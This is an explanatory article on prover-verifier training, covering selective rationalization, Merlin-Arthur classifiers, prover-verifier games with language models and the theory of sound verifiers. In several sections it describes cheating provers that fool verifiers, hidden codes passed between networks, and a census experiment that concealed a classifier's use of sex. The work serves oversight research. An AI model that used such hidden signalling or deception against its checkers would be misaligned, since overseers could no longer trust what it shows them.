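# Training neural networks with a helpful prover and a cheating prover to make them robust

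## How a learner is trained with a helper and a cheat

Prover-verifier training is a family of machine-learning methods in which one neural network, the verifier, learns to answer questions from evidence that other networks, the provers, choose. A helpful prover is rewarded when the verifier reaches the right answer, and a cheating prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts a wrong one. The verifier isn't told which prover sent the evidence, so it can benefit from the helpful prover only by learning which evidence to trust.

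Some researchers want such a verifier to serve as a classifier whose displayed reasons are its real reasons, such as a hiring model that an auditor can inspect. Others want it so that a person or a weak but trusted system can check the work of a stronger system that nobody has grounds to trust. The vocabulary comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to solve and to check. Researchers added the cheating prover to repair a fault in an earlier design that had only the helper.

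### The private code

That earlier design is selective rationalization. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, joined two networks. A selector reads a whole beer review and picks out a few words. A classifier sees only those words and predicts the rating that the reviewer gave for, say, the beer's appearance. Both networks train together to lower one cost:

cost = (prediction − rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

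The λ terms keep the selection short and in connected phrases. The selector is given no labels for which words count as reasons, but it often found sensible ones. For appearance, about 96% of the selected words came from sentences that human annotators had marked as about appearance.

The loss function does not require this, however. The selector's input is the whole review, so if it can predict the answer, it can pass the answer on through any signal that the classifier learns to decode. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls this failure degeneration and gives a simple example in which the selector picks the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. The selection is only one word long and the classifier is always right, but the word does not explain the answer. In a similar example from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise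 Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the selector picks a comma for one class and a full stop for the other.

Trained networks show signs of the same thing. Yu and colleagues gave a selector an extra input, a guess at the label made from the full text, and let it highlight a tenth of each review. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% of a classifier that reads the full text. Judged by accuracy alone, the selector had improved, but the share of highlighted words that agreed with human annotations fell from 86% to 68%. On a harder task, with reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance, they trained a separate classifier on the words that this selector had left out. It scored 85.8%, against 87.0% for the selected words, so most of the real evidence was still in the words left out.

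A code does not have to be accurate on new data. In another run of the 2016 design, the selector mostly picked colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown", and accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% with the full text. Yu and colleagues suspect that the two networks had split the colour words into a positive half and a negative half. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the selected words and did not decode the signal itself.

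### Boats and islands

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem and its solution with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both kinds of picture. The helpful prover cuts a patch out of each picture, and the verifier has to tell from the patch whether the picture is of a boat or an island.

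Suppose the prover sends a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. A verifier that learns this pattern classifies every picture correctly, even though the patches are worthless as evidence. Sea appears as often in pictures of islands as in pictures of boats, so someone who knows only that a picture contains sea can do no better than guess at random, if the classes are equally common.

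Now a cheating prover joins the game, and the code comes apart in four steps.

1. The cheating prover takes a picture of a boat and sends a patch of its sky. The verifier answers "island". Sea from an island picture works just as well in the other direction.
2. These errors cost the verifier, so it learns to answer "Don't know!" when it sees sea or sky.
3. The verifier cannot tell who sent a patch, so it now gives the same answer to the helpful prover's sea and sky. The code no longer earns the helper anything.
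4. The helpful prover switches to patches that the cheating prover cannot find in a picture of the wrong class. A piece of the boat's hull would do.

The argument depends on two rules. The verifier must not know who sent a message, because otherwise it could use the code only for the helper's messages and ignore the rest. The provers may only select parts of a picture, because a prover that could add to it could draw a ship's hull on an island.

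Chang and colleagues had already worked out the cheat's best strategy for a simplified kind of text, in which a review is a bag of words that occur independently of one another. Suppose the helper shows a word in a fraction *f* of the texts from the true class, and the word occurs in a fraction *q* of the texts from the other class. The cheat then does best to show it in min(*f*, *q*) of those other texts, copying the helper until it runs out of texts that contain the word. If commas occur in 90% of both classes, the cheat can match anything the helper does with commas, so they don't help the verifier tell the classes apart. If "delicious" occurs in 30% of good reviews and 5% of bad ones, the helper can show it in 30% and the cheat in at most 5%. The helper therefore gains most from words with a wide gap between the classes, the words a reader would call evidence. Real words are not independent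 ("not" changes the meaning of what follows it). Wäldchen and colleagues object to the assumption for that reason, and their own bounds on the quality of the evidence don't rely on it.

A code also formed in networks trained on census records, and it failed once a cheating prover was added. The goal was a classifier that accepts men and rejects women while hiding that it does so. The helpful prover could show the verifier one attribute per person and was penalized for showing sex. With no cheating prover in the verifier's training objective, the helper learned to show education for men and weekly working hours for women, so the verifier could tell a person's sex from which attribute it was shown. With the cheating prover included and the penalty unchanged, the helper went back to showing sex openly. A heavier penalty made it hide sex, but accuracy then fell to 45%, about what guessing would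 give.

### Interactive proofs, completeness and soundness

The names Merlin and Arthur date from 1985, when László Babai and, independently, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff described proof as a conversation. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier is honest but has little time and no reason to trust the prover. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff let the verifier ask questions and accepted a very small chance that it would believe something false. Babai named the prover Merlin and the verifier Arthur, after the figures from legend. His later essay *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes Merlin as "infinitely intelligent but never trusted" and Arthur as a reasonable but impatient king.

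In the simplest Merlin-Arthur protocol, Merlin sends a single message. Arthur then tosses some coins, does a short calculation and accepts or rejects. The protocol works for a class of statements if two conditions hold:

- when the statement is true, some message leads Arthur to accept with probability at least 2/3;
- when it is false, no message at all leads Arthur to accept with probability above 1/3.

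Arthur can make both kinds of error as rare as he likes by repeating the check with fresh coin flips. Some checks need no coin flips, such as checking that a certain 300-digit number is not prime. Finding a factor might take Arthur centuries, but if Merlin sends one, Arthur can confirm it with a single division. If the number is prime, no message from Merlin will pass this check.

Complexity theorists call the first condition completeness and the second soundness. Their Merlin is a single prover who may or may not be honest. Wäldchen and colleagues use two provers instead, a helpful one called Merlin and a cheating one called Morgana. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a single prover that argues for "yes" on every question, so it helps when the true answer is "yes" and cheats when it is "no".

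In machine learning, the two conditions become rates that a researcher can measure on test data. Completeness is how often the verifier reaches the right answer when the helpful prover supplies the evidence. Soundness is how often it avoids a wrong answer when the cheating prover supplies the evidence. Abstention is the verifier's option to answer "don't know", or to reject the evidence. It counts as a failure with the helper and as a success against the cheat. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which applies the method to high-level concepts extracted from images, uses the same convention. With *A* for the verifier, *M* for the helpful prover, *C* for the cheating prover and *x* for the input:

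completeness = P[ *A*(*M*(*x*)) is the right class ]

soundness = P[ *A*(*C*(*x*)) is the right class or "don't know" ]

With the helper's patches, a verifier might classify 92 of 100 pictures correctly, abstain on 5 and misclassify 3, so its completeness is 92%. With the cheat's patches, it might classify 20 correctly, abstain on 70 and misclassify 10, so its soundness is 90%. Wäldchen and colleagues compute each rate separately for each class and use the lower value of each rate in their guarantees.

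Soundness is a weaker guarantee for neural networks than in complexity theory, where it covers every possible prover. Researchers can measure a network's soundness only against the cheating provers they have, and 99% soundness against a weak prover is little evidence of soundness against a stronger one.

### A helper, a cheat, or both

The training objective that Wäldchen and colleagues use makes it easy to compare the alternatives. The verifier lowers a weighted sum of two losses:

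*L* = (1 − γ) × *L*(helper) + γ × *L*(cheat)

*L*(helper) is the negative log of the probability the verifier assigns to the right class when it sees the helper's evidence. *L*(cheat) is, in effect, the negative log of the total probability it assigns to the right class and "don't know" when it sees the cheat's evidence. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1.

At γ = 0 the training is collaborative, as in the 2016 design. Nothing in the training discourages private codes, since a code such as "sea means boat" brings the loss to zero. The verifier also never sees a message meant to mislead it, and Anil and colleagues found that verifiers trained this way were easy to deceive afterwards.

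At γ = 1 only the cheat counts, so a verifier can reach zero loss by answering "don't know" to every patch, which makes it sound but useless. Ordinary adversarial training, the standard defence against doctored inputs, also pits a learner against an attacker with no helper present, but it avoids this problem because the network normally has to name a class. The attacker looks for a change δ to the input *x*, too small for a person to notice, that makes the network's answer wrong, and the network trains on *x* + δ. Because no one offers it useful evidence, the network gets no practice in using advice from a more capable source that may be dishonest.

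With γ in between, "sea means boat" fails on the cheat's patches, and constant abstention fails on the helper's. Wäldchen and colleagues normally set γ above one half because they put soundness first. The method depends on the cheating prover searching about as well as the helpful one, since a code that the cheat never finds will survive. The verifier may also pick up a tell, a surface cue such as style that gives the cheating prover away. It can then score well in training without checking any evidence, but it will fail against a cheat that lacks the cue. Anil and colleagues therefore do not treat accuracy during training as a sign of success.

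### Co-training and self-play

All of this assumes that the provers keep adapting, because the verifier could memorise the tricks of a fixed cheating prover. Co-training means updating the verifier and the provers in alternation, so that each adapts to the others. (The word also has an older, unrelated meaning in learning from unlabelled data.) In each round of Wäldchen and colleagues' procedure, each prover chooses a set of pixels from a labelled picture, and the verifier adjusts its weights to lower the combined loss on the two masked pictures. The helpful prover then adjusts its weights to lower *L*(helper), and the cheating prover adjusts its weights to raise *L*(cheat). The verifier also trains on unmasked pictures. In some experiments, they replace one or both prover networks with an optimiser that searches for the best mask afresh each time. An optimiser has no weights to update, so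 when it replaces both provers, only the verifier is trained.

Self-play is co-training in which one model plays several roles, as when a chess program improves by playing against itself. Chang and colleagues did something close to this in 2019. For each class, they used one selector network as both helper and cheat because, in their analysis, the two end up favouring the same words, so separate networks would largely learn the same thing. The true label was an extra input that set the role, and the two roles kept separate, competing objectives. With a language model, a change of prompt can set the role.

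### Three meanings of robustness

Authors in this field call a verifier robust, or imply as much, in three senses that can come apart.

One kind of robustness is the verifier's ability to avoid the wrong answer even when an agent picks evidence to mislead it. Soundness measures this directly, but the measurement is limited by the cheating prover used in the test.

Training is also meant to make the learner rely on evidence that really bears on the answer. Neither completeness nor soundness is enough to show this alone, since the boat and island code has perfect completeness and a learner that always abstains has perfect soundness. High scores on both are much better evidence, but only relative to the data. Wäldchen and colleagues removed marital status and family relationship from the census records in their hiring experiment, because both correlate so strongly with sex that the helper could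 have used them to signal it. The cheating prover can expose a pattern that the helper invented, but it has few counterexamples to send when the pattern is already in the data. If almost every boat picture in a collection showed water and almost no island picture did, water would pass every test in the game as evidence for "boat".

The remaining sense is abstention when evidence is missing. This can happen without an adversary, for example when a picture is badly cropped or a document does not contain the answer. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that hiding part of an object should never make a classifier identify it as a different object, and that hiding all of it should make the classifier answer "Don't know!". A verifier can learn to abstain on the misleading patches that its cheating prover tends to send, yet still guess when evidence is missing in a way that the cheating prover never produced.

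None of these is robustness in the sense of ordinary adversarial training. The provers in a Merlin-Arthur classifier hide parts of a picture and leave the remaining pixels unchanged, so the verifier is not trained against tiny changes to pixel values.

### Chronology

- 2016: Lei and colleagues, selective rationalization
- 2019: Yu and colleagues, degeneration; Chang and colleagues, the cheating selector
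- 2021: Anil and colleagues, prover-verifier games
- 2024: Wäldchen and colleagues, Merlin-Arthur classifiers; Kirchner and colleagues, prover-verifier games with language models
- 2025: *Neural Concept Verifier*

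## Theory of which rules of play produce a sound verifier

A cheating prover gives the verifier a reason to check evidence, but the same players and losses can produce either a sound protocol or a prover that reveals nothing, depending on who commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues worked out which orders lead to which outcome. Their theorems rest on strong assumptions, and later work has examined which results still hold when those assumptions fail.

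### One prover that always argues for "yes"

Their game has one verifier and one prover. Every question has a right answer, yes or no. The prover sees the input and sends a message, and the verifier then gives "yes" some probability *v*. Each player tries to lower its own average loss:

verifier's loss = −log(probability given to the right answer)

prover's loss = −log(probability given to "yes") = −log *v*

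Let *v* be the probability the verifier gives to "yes". When the right answer is yes, both players have a loss of −log *v*, so anything that helps the verifier helps the prover. When the right answer is no, the prover's loss is still −log *v* but the verifier's is −log(1 − *v*), so their interests are opposed. For example, if *v* is 0.9, both losses are 0.11 when the right answer is yes. When it is no, the prover's loss is still 0.11, but the verifier's is 2.30.

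The aim is a verifier with perfect completeness, meaning that some prover can convince it in every true case, and perfect soundness, meaning that no prover can convince it in any false case.

### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

A strategy in this game is a rule for responding to any input, so a neural network's strategy is its full set of weights. Two kinds of stable outcome matter.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its loss by changing its own strategy while the other player's stays fixed. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads and the other follows. The follower always plays its best reply, and the leader chooses with that reply in mind. With *V* for the verifier's strategy and *P* for the prover's:

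Nash: *V* minimises *L*(verifier) for fixed *P*, and *P* minimises *L*(prover) for fixed *V*

Stackelberg, verifier leading: *V* minimises *L*(verifier) when *P* is the prover's best reply to *V*

A tax office that publishes its audit rules is a leader in this sense, because it writes them knowing that people will file whatever return suits them best under those rules.

### Eight orders of play

The players can commit at the same time, or either can go first. The instance, an input with its correct answer, can appear before, between or after their choices. This gives eight games. For each game, Anil and colleagues asked whether a complete and sound protocol is always an equilibrium (necessity) and whether every equilibrium is complete and sound (sufficiency).

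| Order of play | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | yes | yes | none |
| Verifier, instance, prover | yes | yes | none |
| Both at once, then instance | yes | no | coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | no | no | flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Instance, then both at once | no | no | trivial verifier |
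| Instance, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |

**Trivial verifier.** If the verifier picks its strategy after seeing the instance, it can pick "always answer yes" when the correct answer is yes and "always answer no" otherwise. It then has zero loss without checking anything. In practice, a network is trained on many questions, but a verifier large enough to memorise them is in much the same position.

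A prover that commits first does best with a **flood-the-zone** strategy, which tells the verifier nothing. Suppose half the answers are yes and the verifier can't work them out alone. Its best reply to each message is to give "yes" the probability *v* that the message warrants, and these probabilities average one half whatever the prover sends. The prover's loss is −log *v*, a convex curve that rises more steeply as *v* falls. Its average loss is therefore lowest when *v* is always one half, which happens when the messages carry no information. In Anil and colleagues' example, a prover that reveals the answer has an infinite loss, because the verifier gives "yes" zero probability when the answer is no. A prover that always sends the same blank message has a loss of only log 2, or about 0.69.

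The prover's incentive to stay silent depends on the shape of its loss. If the loss were simply 1 − *v*, it would average one half whatever the prover sent, so silence would not lower it.

When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, a sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so are some useless ones. Suppose the verifier answers "yes" half the time whatever message it receives, and the prover always sends a blank. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the blanks carry no information and the verifier ignores the prover's messages. They face a coordination problem, since they would have to change together to improve.

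### Why the verifier should commit first

If a protocol is complete and sound, the prover can convince the verifier in every true case and cannot do so in any false one. The verifier's loss is therefore zero, and neither player gains by changing strategy, so the protocol is an equilibrium. This holds whether the verifier commits first or both players commit at once.

Suppose the verifier leads but its strategy is not complete and sound. Then either no message fully convinces it in some true case, or some message can fool it in a false case, and the prover will send that message. Either way, the verifier's loss is above zero. Anil and colleagues assume that a complete and sound strategy is available. If the verifier committed to that strategy instead, the prover's best reply would be to send good proofs, and the verifier's loss would fall to zero, so the original outcome was not an equilibrium.

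The second argument fails when play is simultaneous. If only the verifier switches to the perfect strategy, it still receives the old messages, which may all be blank.

The proof has a small gap. A perfect verifier gives "yes" zero probability in false cases, so a prover that commits to a strategy before seeing the instance has infinite average loss. Strictly speaking, it then gains nothing by sending good proofs in true cases. The gap closes if the prover chooses its message after seeing the instance, or if the verifier never assigns any answer zero probability.

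Every verifier-leading equilibrium in this game is also a Nash equilibrium. Anil and colleagues therefore trained their networks with ordinary alternating updates, a way to search for a Nash equilibrium. They then froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it, to test whether the verifier would also work as a leader.

### The erasure channel by hand

Anil and colleagues asked whether gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, would find the good equilibrium. To study this, they used an erasure channel, a line that may lose a bit but never flips it.

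The input *x* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier has to identify *x* from the message alone. The prover can send "1" only when *x* = 1 and "0" only when *x* = 0, but it can always send a blank. (The original game has several kinds of blank, which all behave alike.) The prover can't forge the message "1" as evidence, just as it can't forge a piece of hull in a game where provers may not paint on the pictures.

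Let *a* be how often the prover sends "1" when *x* = 1, and *b* how often it sends "0" when *x* = 0. A small smoothing term λ keeps the verifier's probabilities away from 0 and 1. Its best replies, as probabilities of answering "1", are:

*q*(1) = (1 + λ) / (1 + 2λ)

*q*(0) = λ / (1 + 2λ)

*q*(blank) = (1 − *a* + λ*S*) / (*S*(1 + 2λ)), where *S* = 2 − *a* − *b*

Without λ, *q*(blank) is just the share of blanks that come from *x* = 1. The prover's loss, added up over the two inputs, is:

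*L* = −*a* log *q*(1) − *b* log *q*(0) − *S* log *q*(blank)

The starting values are *a* = *b* = 0.5 and λ = 0.05. The verifier answers "1" with probability 0.95 after a "1", 0.05 after a "0" and 0.50 after a blank.

In simultaneous play, the prover treats these probabilities as fixed. The slope of its loss is log(*q*(blank)/*q*(1)) = −0.65 in *a* and log(*q*(blank)/*q*(0)) = 2.40 in *b*. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so *a* rises and *b* falls. The prover therefore sends its proof more often when it has one and sends a blank more often when it doesn't. By the time *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, most blanks come from *x* = 0, and *q*(blank) has dropped to 0.15. Because blanks now convince the verifier less often, the prover has more reason to send "1" when it can. The process ends at *a* = 1, with the verifier treating a blank like a "0".

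Under the paper's Theorem 4, the prover ends up sending only "1" when *x* = 1, provided that it starts by giving every permitted message some probability and the learning rates are reasonable. The verifier answers "1" with probability 1 − ε after that message and ε after any other, where ε is small and depends on the smoothing.

A prover that moves first also accounts for how its choices change *q*(blank). Each extra "1" makes a blank stronger evidence that *x* = 0. This effect changes the slope in *a* from −0.65 to +0.26, while the slope in *b* remains positive, at 1.49, so both *a* and *b* now fall. By Theorem 5, they fall to zero from any such start and at any learning rates, so the prover ends up sending only blanks. Its average loss per input is then 0.69, compared with 1.57 in the sound outcome.

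The two theorems differ in whether the prover anticipates the verifier's reaction. The proof of Theorem 4 also requires the verifier to learn much faster than the prover, so that the verifier has always settled on its best reply. Small networks trained on this game also reached the sound outcome, but the proof covers a game with only a handful of parameters.

### When the provers write solutions

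In Anil and colleagues' game, cheating means arguing for a false "yes". A language model that solves maths problems can cheat differently, by writing a wrong solution that looks right. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the theory to this setting. The verifier gives each solution a score *v* between 0 and 1, and its loss is smallest when correct solutions score 1 and incorrect ones score 0. One model plays both provers under different prompts. A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the cheating role if it is incorrect.

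Write *r*(*v*, 1) for the reward of a solution that fits its role and *r*(*v*, 0) for one that doesn't. The reward must meet two conditions:

- any solution that fits its role earns more than any that doesn't, so *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for all scores;
- among solutions that fit, a higher score earns more, so *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂.

A reward of 1 + *v* for solutions that fit the prover's role and 0 for all others would meet this requirement. Under these conditions, and if provers can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, Kirchner and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that completeness and soundness together are equivalent to a verifier-leading equilibrium. Completeness requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly and the verifier to give each of those solutions a score of 1.

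The first condition stops the cheating prover from switching to correct solutions. Against a perfect verifier, every wrong solution scores 0, so a prover rewarded only for its score would make that switch. The second condition makes the cheating prover look for wrong solutions that score above 0. If one exists, the prover gains by switching to it from a wrong solution that scores 0 and, because of the first condition, from a correct solution. An outcome in which the verifier gives some wrong solution a score above 0 is therefore not an equilibrium.

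Satisfying the conditions doesn't guarantee good training. The reward that worked best in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments violates the first condition, because it gives a fixed penalty to every solution with a below-average score, even if the solution fits its role. A reward that essentially satisfies both conditions worked less well.

### The assumption of a perfect verifier

Both theorems need a verifier that can reach zero loss. Anil and colleagues state this as an assumption, and Kirchner and colleagues rely on it in their proof. It holds in the erasure channel because nobody can forge a "1". Suppose the prover could forge a "1" in a tenth of the cases where *x* = 0. It would do so whenever it could, and the verifier's best reply, ignoring the smoothing, would be to answer "1" with probability 10/11 after seeing a "1". These strategies would form a Nash equilibrium, yet each forgery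 would succeed with that same probability. No order of play can fix this, because the forged message looks exactly like the real one.

Requiring zero error limits which problems a proof system can handle. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) point out in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that any problem with a zero-error proof system must lie in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a fixed procedure can check. Interactive proofs can handle much harder problems because they tolerate a small chance of the verifier being fooled.

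Hammond and Adam-Day argue that once the verifier may make errors, equilibrium in Anil and colleagues' game is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof. Their four-input example shows only that equilibrium isn't necessary. One protocol in it accepts every true input and accepts false ones at most 5/8 of the time, but it isn't an equilibrium because the prover could deceive the verifier more often by changing strategy.

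The other half, an example of an equilibrium that isn't a valid proof, doesn't work as printed because the prover uses a strategy that another of its strategies always matches or beats. In the game's actual equilibrium, the verifier mixes two checks evenly. It accepts every true input and half of the false ones, which counts as valid under the paper's definition. The worry behind the example is still reasonable, since a verifier that minimises average loss can get a rare input wrong if this improves its results on common ones.

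Their remedy is to replace average losses with worst cases, in a game where the verifier can also ask questions:

verifier's loss = worst error on true inputs + worst error on false inputs

prover's loss = worst error on true inputs − worst error on false inputs

An error is the probability of a wrong decision on a given input. If a valid proof system exists, a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium of this game. "Valid" means only that the worst error on true claims and the worst error on false claims add up to less than 1, so a verifier that always accepts true claims and accepts each false claim with probability 0.99 would qualify. Repeating the check, as Arthur does, widens the gap between how often the verifier accepts true and false claims, but for a network this works only if its answers to the same input vary at random from run to run.

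A finite training set gives a much better estimate of a network's average loss than of its worst-case loss. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that training on the average loss is enough under two conditions. The worst loss in the sample must be close to the worst loss over all inputs, and the verifier with the lowest average loss must have nearly the lowest worst-case loss. They say that these conditions don't always hold. The alternative is to add an adversary that picks the hardest inputs, but this adversary must be able to produce any input along with its correct answer.

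### Unrestricted provers and reaching the equilibrium

Kirchner and colleagues' proof changes the prover's solution to one problem without changing its solutions to any others. A neural network usually can't do this, because its weights affect its output on every problem. A flaw in the verifier may therefore remain because this prover can't exploit it without doing worse on other problems, while a stronger or differently trained prover could. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against cheating provers from the same model family as the helpful one, because they wanted to ask whether a verifier can trust a system of a given size and training method.

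Training may also stop somewhere other than an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues have no guarantee that large networks will find one efficiently, and they aim for an approximate, local equilibrium. Anil and colleagues warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

A known method moves toward a verifier-leading equilibrium, at least when it starts near one. As Hammond and Adam-Day describe it, the prover learns quickly and the verifier slowly, the opposite of the speeds in the proof of Theorem 4. The verifier's updates also include a term for how the prover will respond. Computing this term exactly involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the prover, which is impractical for a large network. Some approximations need less computation, but some of these may not converge.

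### A fixed verifier with proved soundness

One way to avoid these problems is not to train the verifier. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a verification algorithm that a person writes for a particular task and proves sound. A self-proving model first gives an answer and then answers the verifier's questions about it over several rounds. On any input, no prover can make the verifier accept a wrong answer with probability above *s*, even if the prover knows the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power.

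Training then only has to improve the model, which can imitate transcripts of conversations that the verifier accepted or learn by reinforcement, with acceptance as the reward. A cheating prover isn't needed, because the verifier has nothing to learn from it.

The model's correctness is guaranteed only on average. If the verifier accepts the model's answers with probability β over some distribution of inputs, the model is correct on at least a share β − *s* of those inputs, or 89% when β = 0.90 and *s* = 0.01. The verifier's guarantee holds for each input separately: it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*. By itself, this doesn't limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a model were right only 1% of the time and always proved its right answers, a verifier with *s* = 0.01 could accept almost as many wrong answers as right ones. A smaller *s* or a better model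 would solve this.

The main limit is that the task must already have a known proof system. In principle, one exists for any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but nobody knows how to write one for judging whether an essay is well argued. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient proofs to computations that consult an oracle, a black box that answers queries. This widens the range of tasks, but people still have to design the verifier.

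Even a proved guarantee depends on the verifier carrying out its checks correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly. This assumption is reasonable for a short program, but a person checking a language model's argument will sometimes make mistakes.

### Learning a sound verifier from finite data

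*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies how much data it takes to learn a sound verifier for tasks without a hand-written one. The learner checks reasoning step by step. The examples can arrive in any order, even from a generator that reacts to the learner's earlier decisions. After each decision, the learner finds out which step, if any, was the first wrong one. It makes a soundness mistake when it accepts a wrong step and a completeness mistake when it rejects a correct one.

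If a learner may make both soundness and completeness mistakes, it can choose among *n* candidate verifiers by following the majority of those that still fit the data. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining candidates, so the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of *n*. A learner that must never make a soundness mistake can be forced to make *n* − 1 completeness mistakes.

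To see why, suppose that each candidate rejects exactly one step. The cautious learner must reject every step that any remaining candidate rejects, and each wrong rejection eliminates only one candidate. A learner allowed one soundness mistake can accept every step until it makes that mistake, which identifies the right candidate.

In Balcan and colleagues' bound, allowing even a few soundness mistakes greatly lowers the limit on total mistakes. For a million candidate verifiers, the limit is 999,999 if no soundness mistakes are allowed, 1,413 with one allowed, 181 with two and 19 with eighteen. These are worst cases, and some families of verifiers are much easier to learn. However, a neural network has far more than a million possible settings, so a learner could be unable to achieve the perfect soundness in Anil and colleagues' theorem even when a perfect verifier exists.

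An earlier paper, *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), considers learning from correct reasoning alone, with no examples of cheating. This can be sound if the learned verifier accepts a piece of reasoning only when every candidate verifier that fits the training data accepts it. The right verifier is always among those candidates, so the learned verifier never accepts anything that the right one would reject. However, Balcan and colleagues report that perfect soundness can again require many examples, in proportion to the number of candidates, even when the examples all come from one fixed distribution.

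Their results also give a reason to train the verifier on reactions to its own decisions, as co-training does, rather than only on conversations between the generator and an expert verifier. In their construction, the learned verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, and the generator responds with a kind of wrong step that rarely appears in the expert's conversations. With the same amount of data, learning from the expert's conversations can multiply the rate of soundness errors by a factor that grows with the complexity of the verifier class. These guarantees still assume that some verifier in the class agrees with the expert on every step, which is similar to Anil and colleagues' assumption of a perfect verifier.

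## Theory of what measured error rates guarantee

The equilibrium theorems describe a verifier that makes no errors. Wäldchen and colleagues study a trained verifier that makes some. They derive a lower bound on how much the helpful prover's evidence reveals about the right class, using the verifier's completeness and soundness on test data. The bound also contains two quantities that nobody can measure on most real datasets, and whether it guarantees anything depends on how large they are.

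### Checking the evidence directly

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "boat" and outputs a patch of it as the reason. The direct way to check this reason is to gather every photograph that contains the same patch and count how many show boats. This works for small patches of very simple pictures. In a collection of detailed photographs, a patch large enough to show a boat will probably occur only once, so there are no other photographs to compare.

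Some researchers keep part of a picture, use a model to fill in the rest many times, and measure how often the class stays the same. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that if every ship in the training data is on water, the model fills in water around a cut-out ship. A faulty classifier that detects only water then answers correctly, and its answer is wrongly attributed to the ship. A cruder model fills in random noise, which can create evidence that wasn't in the original picture. For example, a cat-shaped piece cut from an all-black picture looks like a cat when surrounded by noise. Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, adds that there is no known way to bound how far such a model is from the real data.

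Completeness and soundness avoid this problem, since measuring them requires neither repeated patches nor a model of the data.

### Precision and information

A feature is a part of an input, such as a set of pixels with their positions and values. Its precision for a class is the share of inputs containing it that belong to that class. In a collection of 500 boat pictures and 500 island pictures, a certain piece of hull might occur in 45 boat pictures and 5 island pictures. Its precision for "boat" would then be 45/50, or 0.9. A patch of sea that occurs in 200 pictures of each kind would have a precision of 0.5.

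Entropy measures how uncertain the class is, in bits. For two classes with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Before any feature is seen, the uncertainty is *H*(0.5) = 1 bit. Knowing that the picture contains the piece of hull reduces it to *H*(0.9) = 0.47 bits, so the hull provides 0.53 bits of information, while the patch of sea provides none.

Wäldchen and colleagues call this reduction mutual information, but in textbooks that term means an average that also counts the inputs without the feature. The difference matters for rare features, because if 1% of pictures contain a feature, knowing whether a picture contains it gives at most 0.08 bits of mutual information in the textbook sense, however precise the feature is. *Neural Concept Verifier* restates the result given below with the textbook meaning, which makes the result false.

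To score a helpful prover, take the feature it sends for each input, work out that feature's precision for the input's own class, and average over all inputs. Then:

average information ≥ *H*(class) − *H*(average precision)

With equally common classes, an average precision of 0.8 guarantees 0.28 bits, 0.95 guarantees 0.71, and 0.5 guarantees none. A lower bound on precision can replace the exact value in the formula only if the bound is above 0.5. The entropy curve is symmetric, so a bound of 0.2 would also give 0.28 bits, even though the actual precision of the prover's features might be 0.5.

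A high average precision allows some imprecise features, but it limits how many inputs can have them. For example, if the average precision is 0.8, at least half of the inputs get a feature with a precision of 0.6 or more.

A feature can have high precision without being meaningful to a person. If features are exact pixel values, a patch of plain sky that occurs in only one picture has a precision of 1, since that picture has only one class. The bound does not distinguish such a patch from a hull. Wäldchen's blog post *Interactive Classification 2* therefore defines a feature more generally as a set of inputs, which could include every picture with a shifted or rotated copy of the patch. The guarantee is more informative when features recur across pictures in this way.

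### Theorem 2.7: perfect evidence on most of the data

Fix the helpful prover's strategy. Call an input a failure if the verifier doesn't give the right class on the helper's evidence, or if a cheating prover can make it give the wrong class. Let ε be the lowest failure rate that any verifier can reach against a perfect cheating prover:

ε = min over verifiers, max over cheating provers, of P[ *x* is a failure ]

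Theorem 2.7 guarantees that the helper's features have a precision of exactly 1 on some part of the data that makes up at least a 1 − ε share of the whole, meaning that the feature determines the class there.

The proof removes every picture on which the best verifier fails. Suppose the feature that the helper sends for one remaining picture also occurs in another. The verifier answers the first picture's class when it sees that feature. If the second picture belonged to the other class, the cheat could send the same feature and get a wrong answer, so the second picture would have been removed. The two pictures must therefore have the same class.

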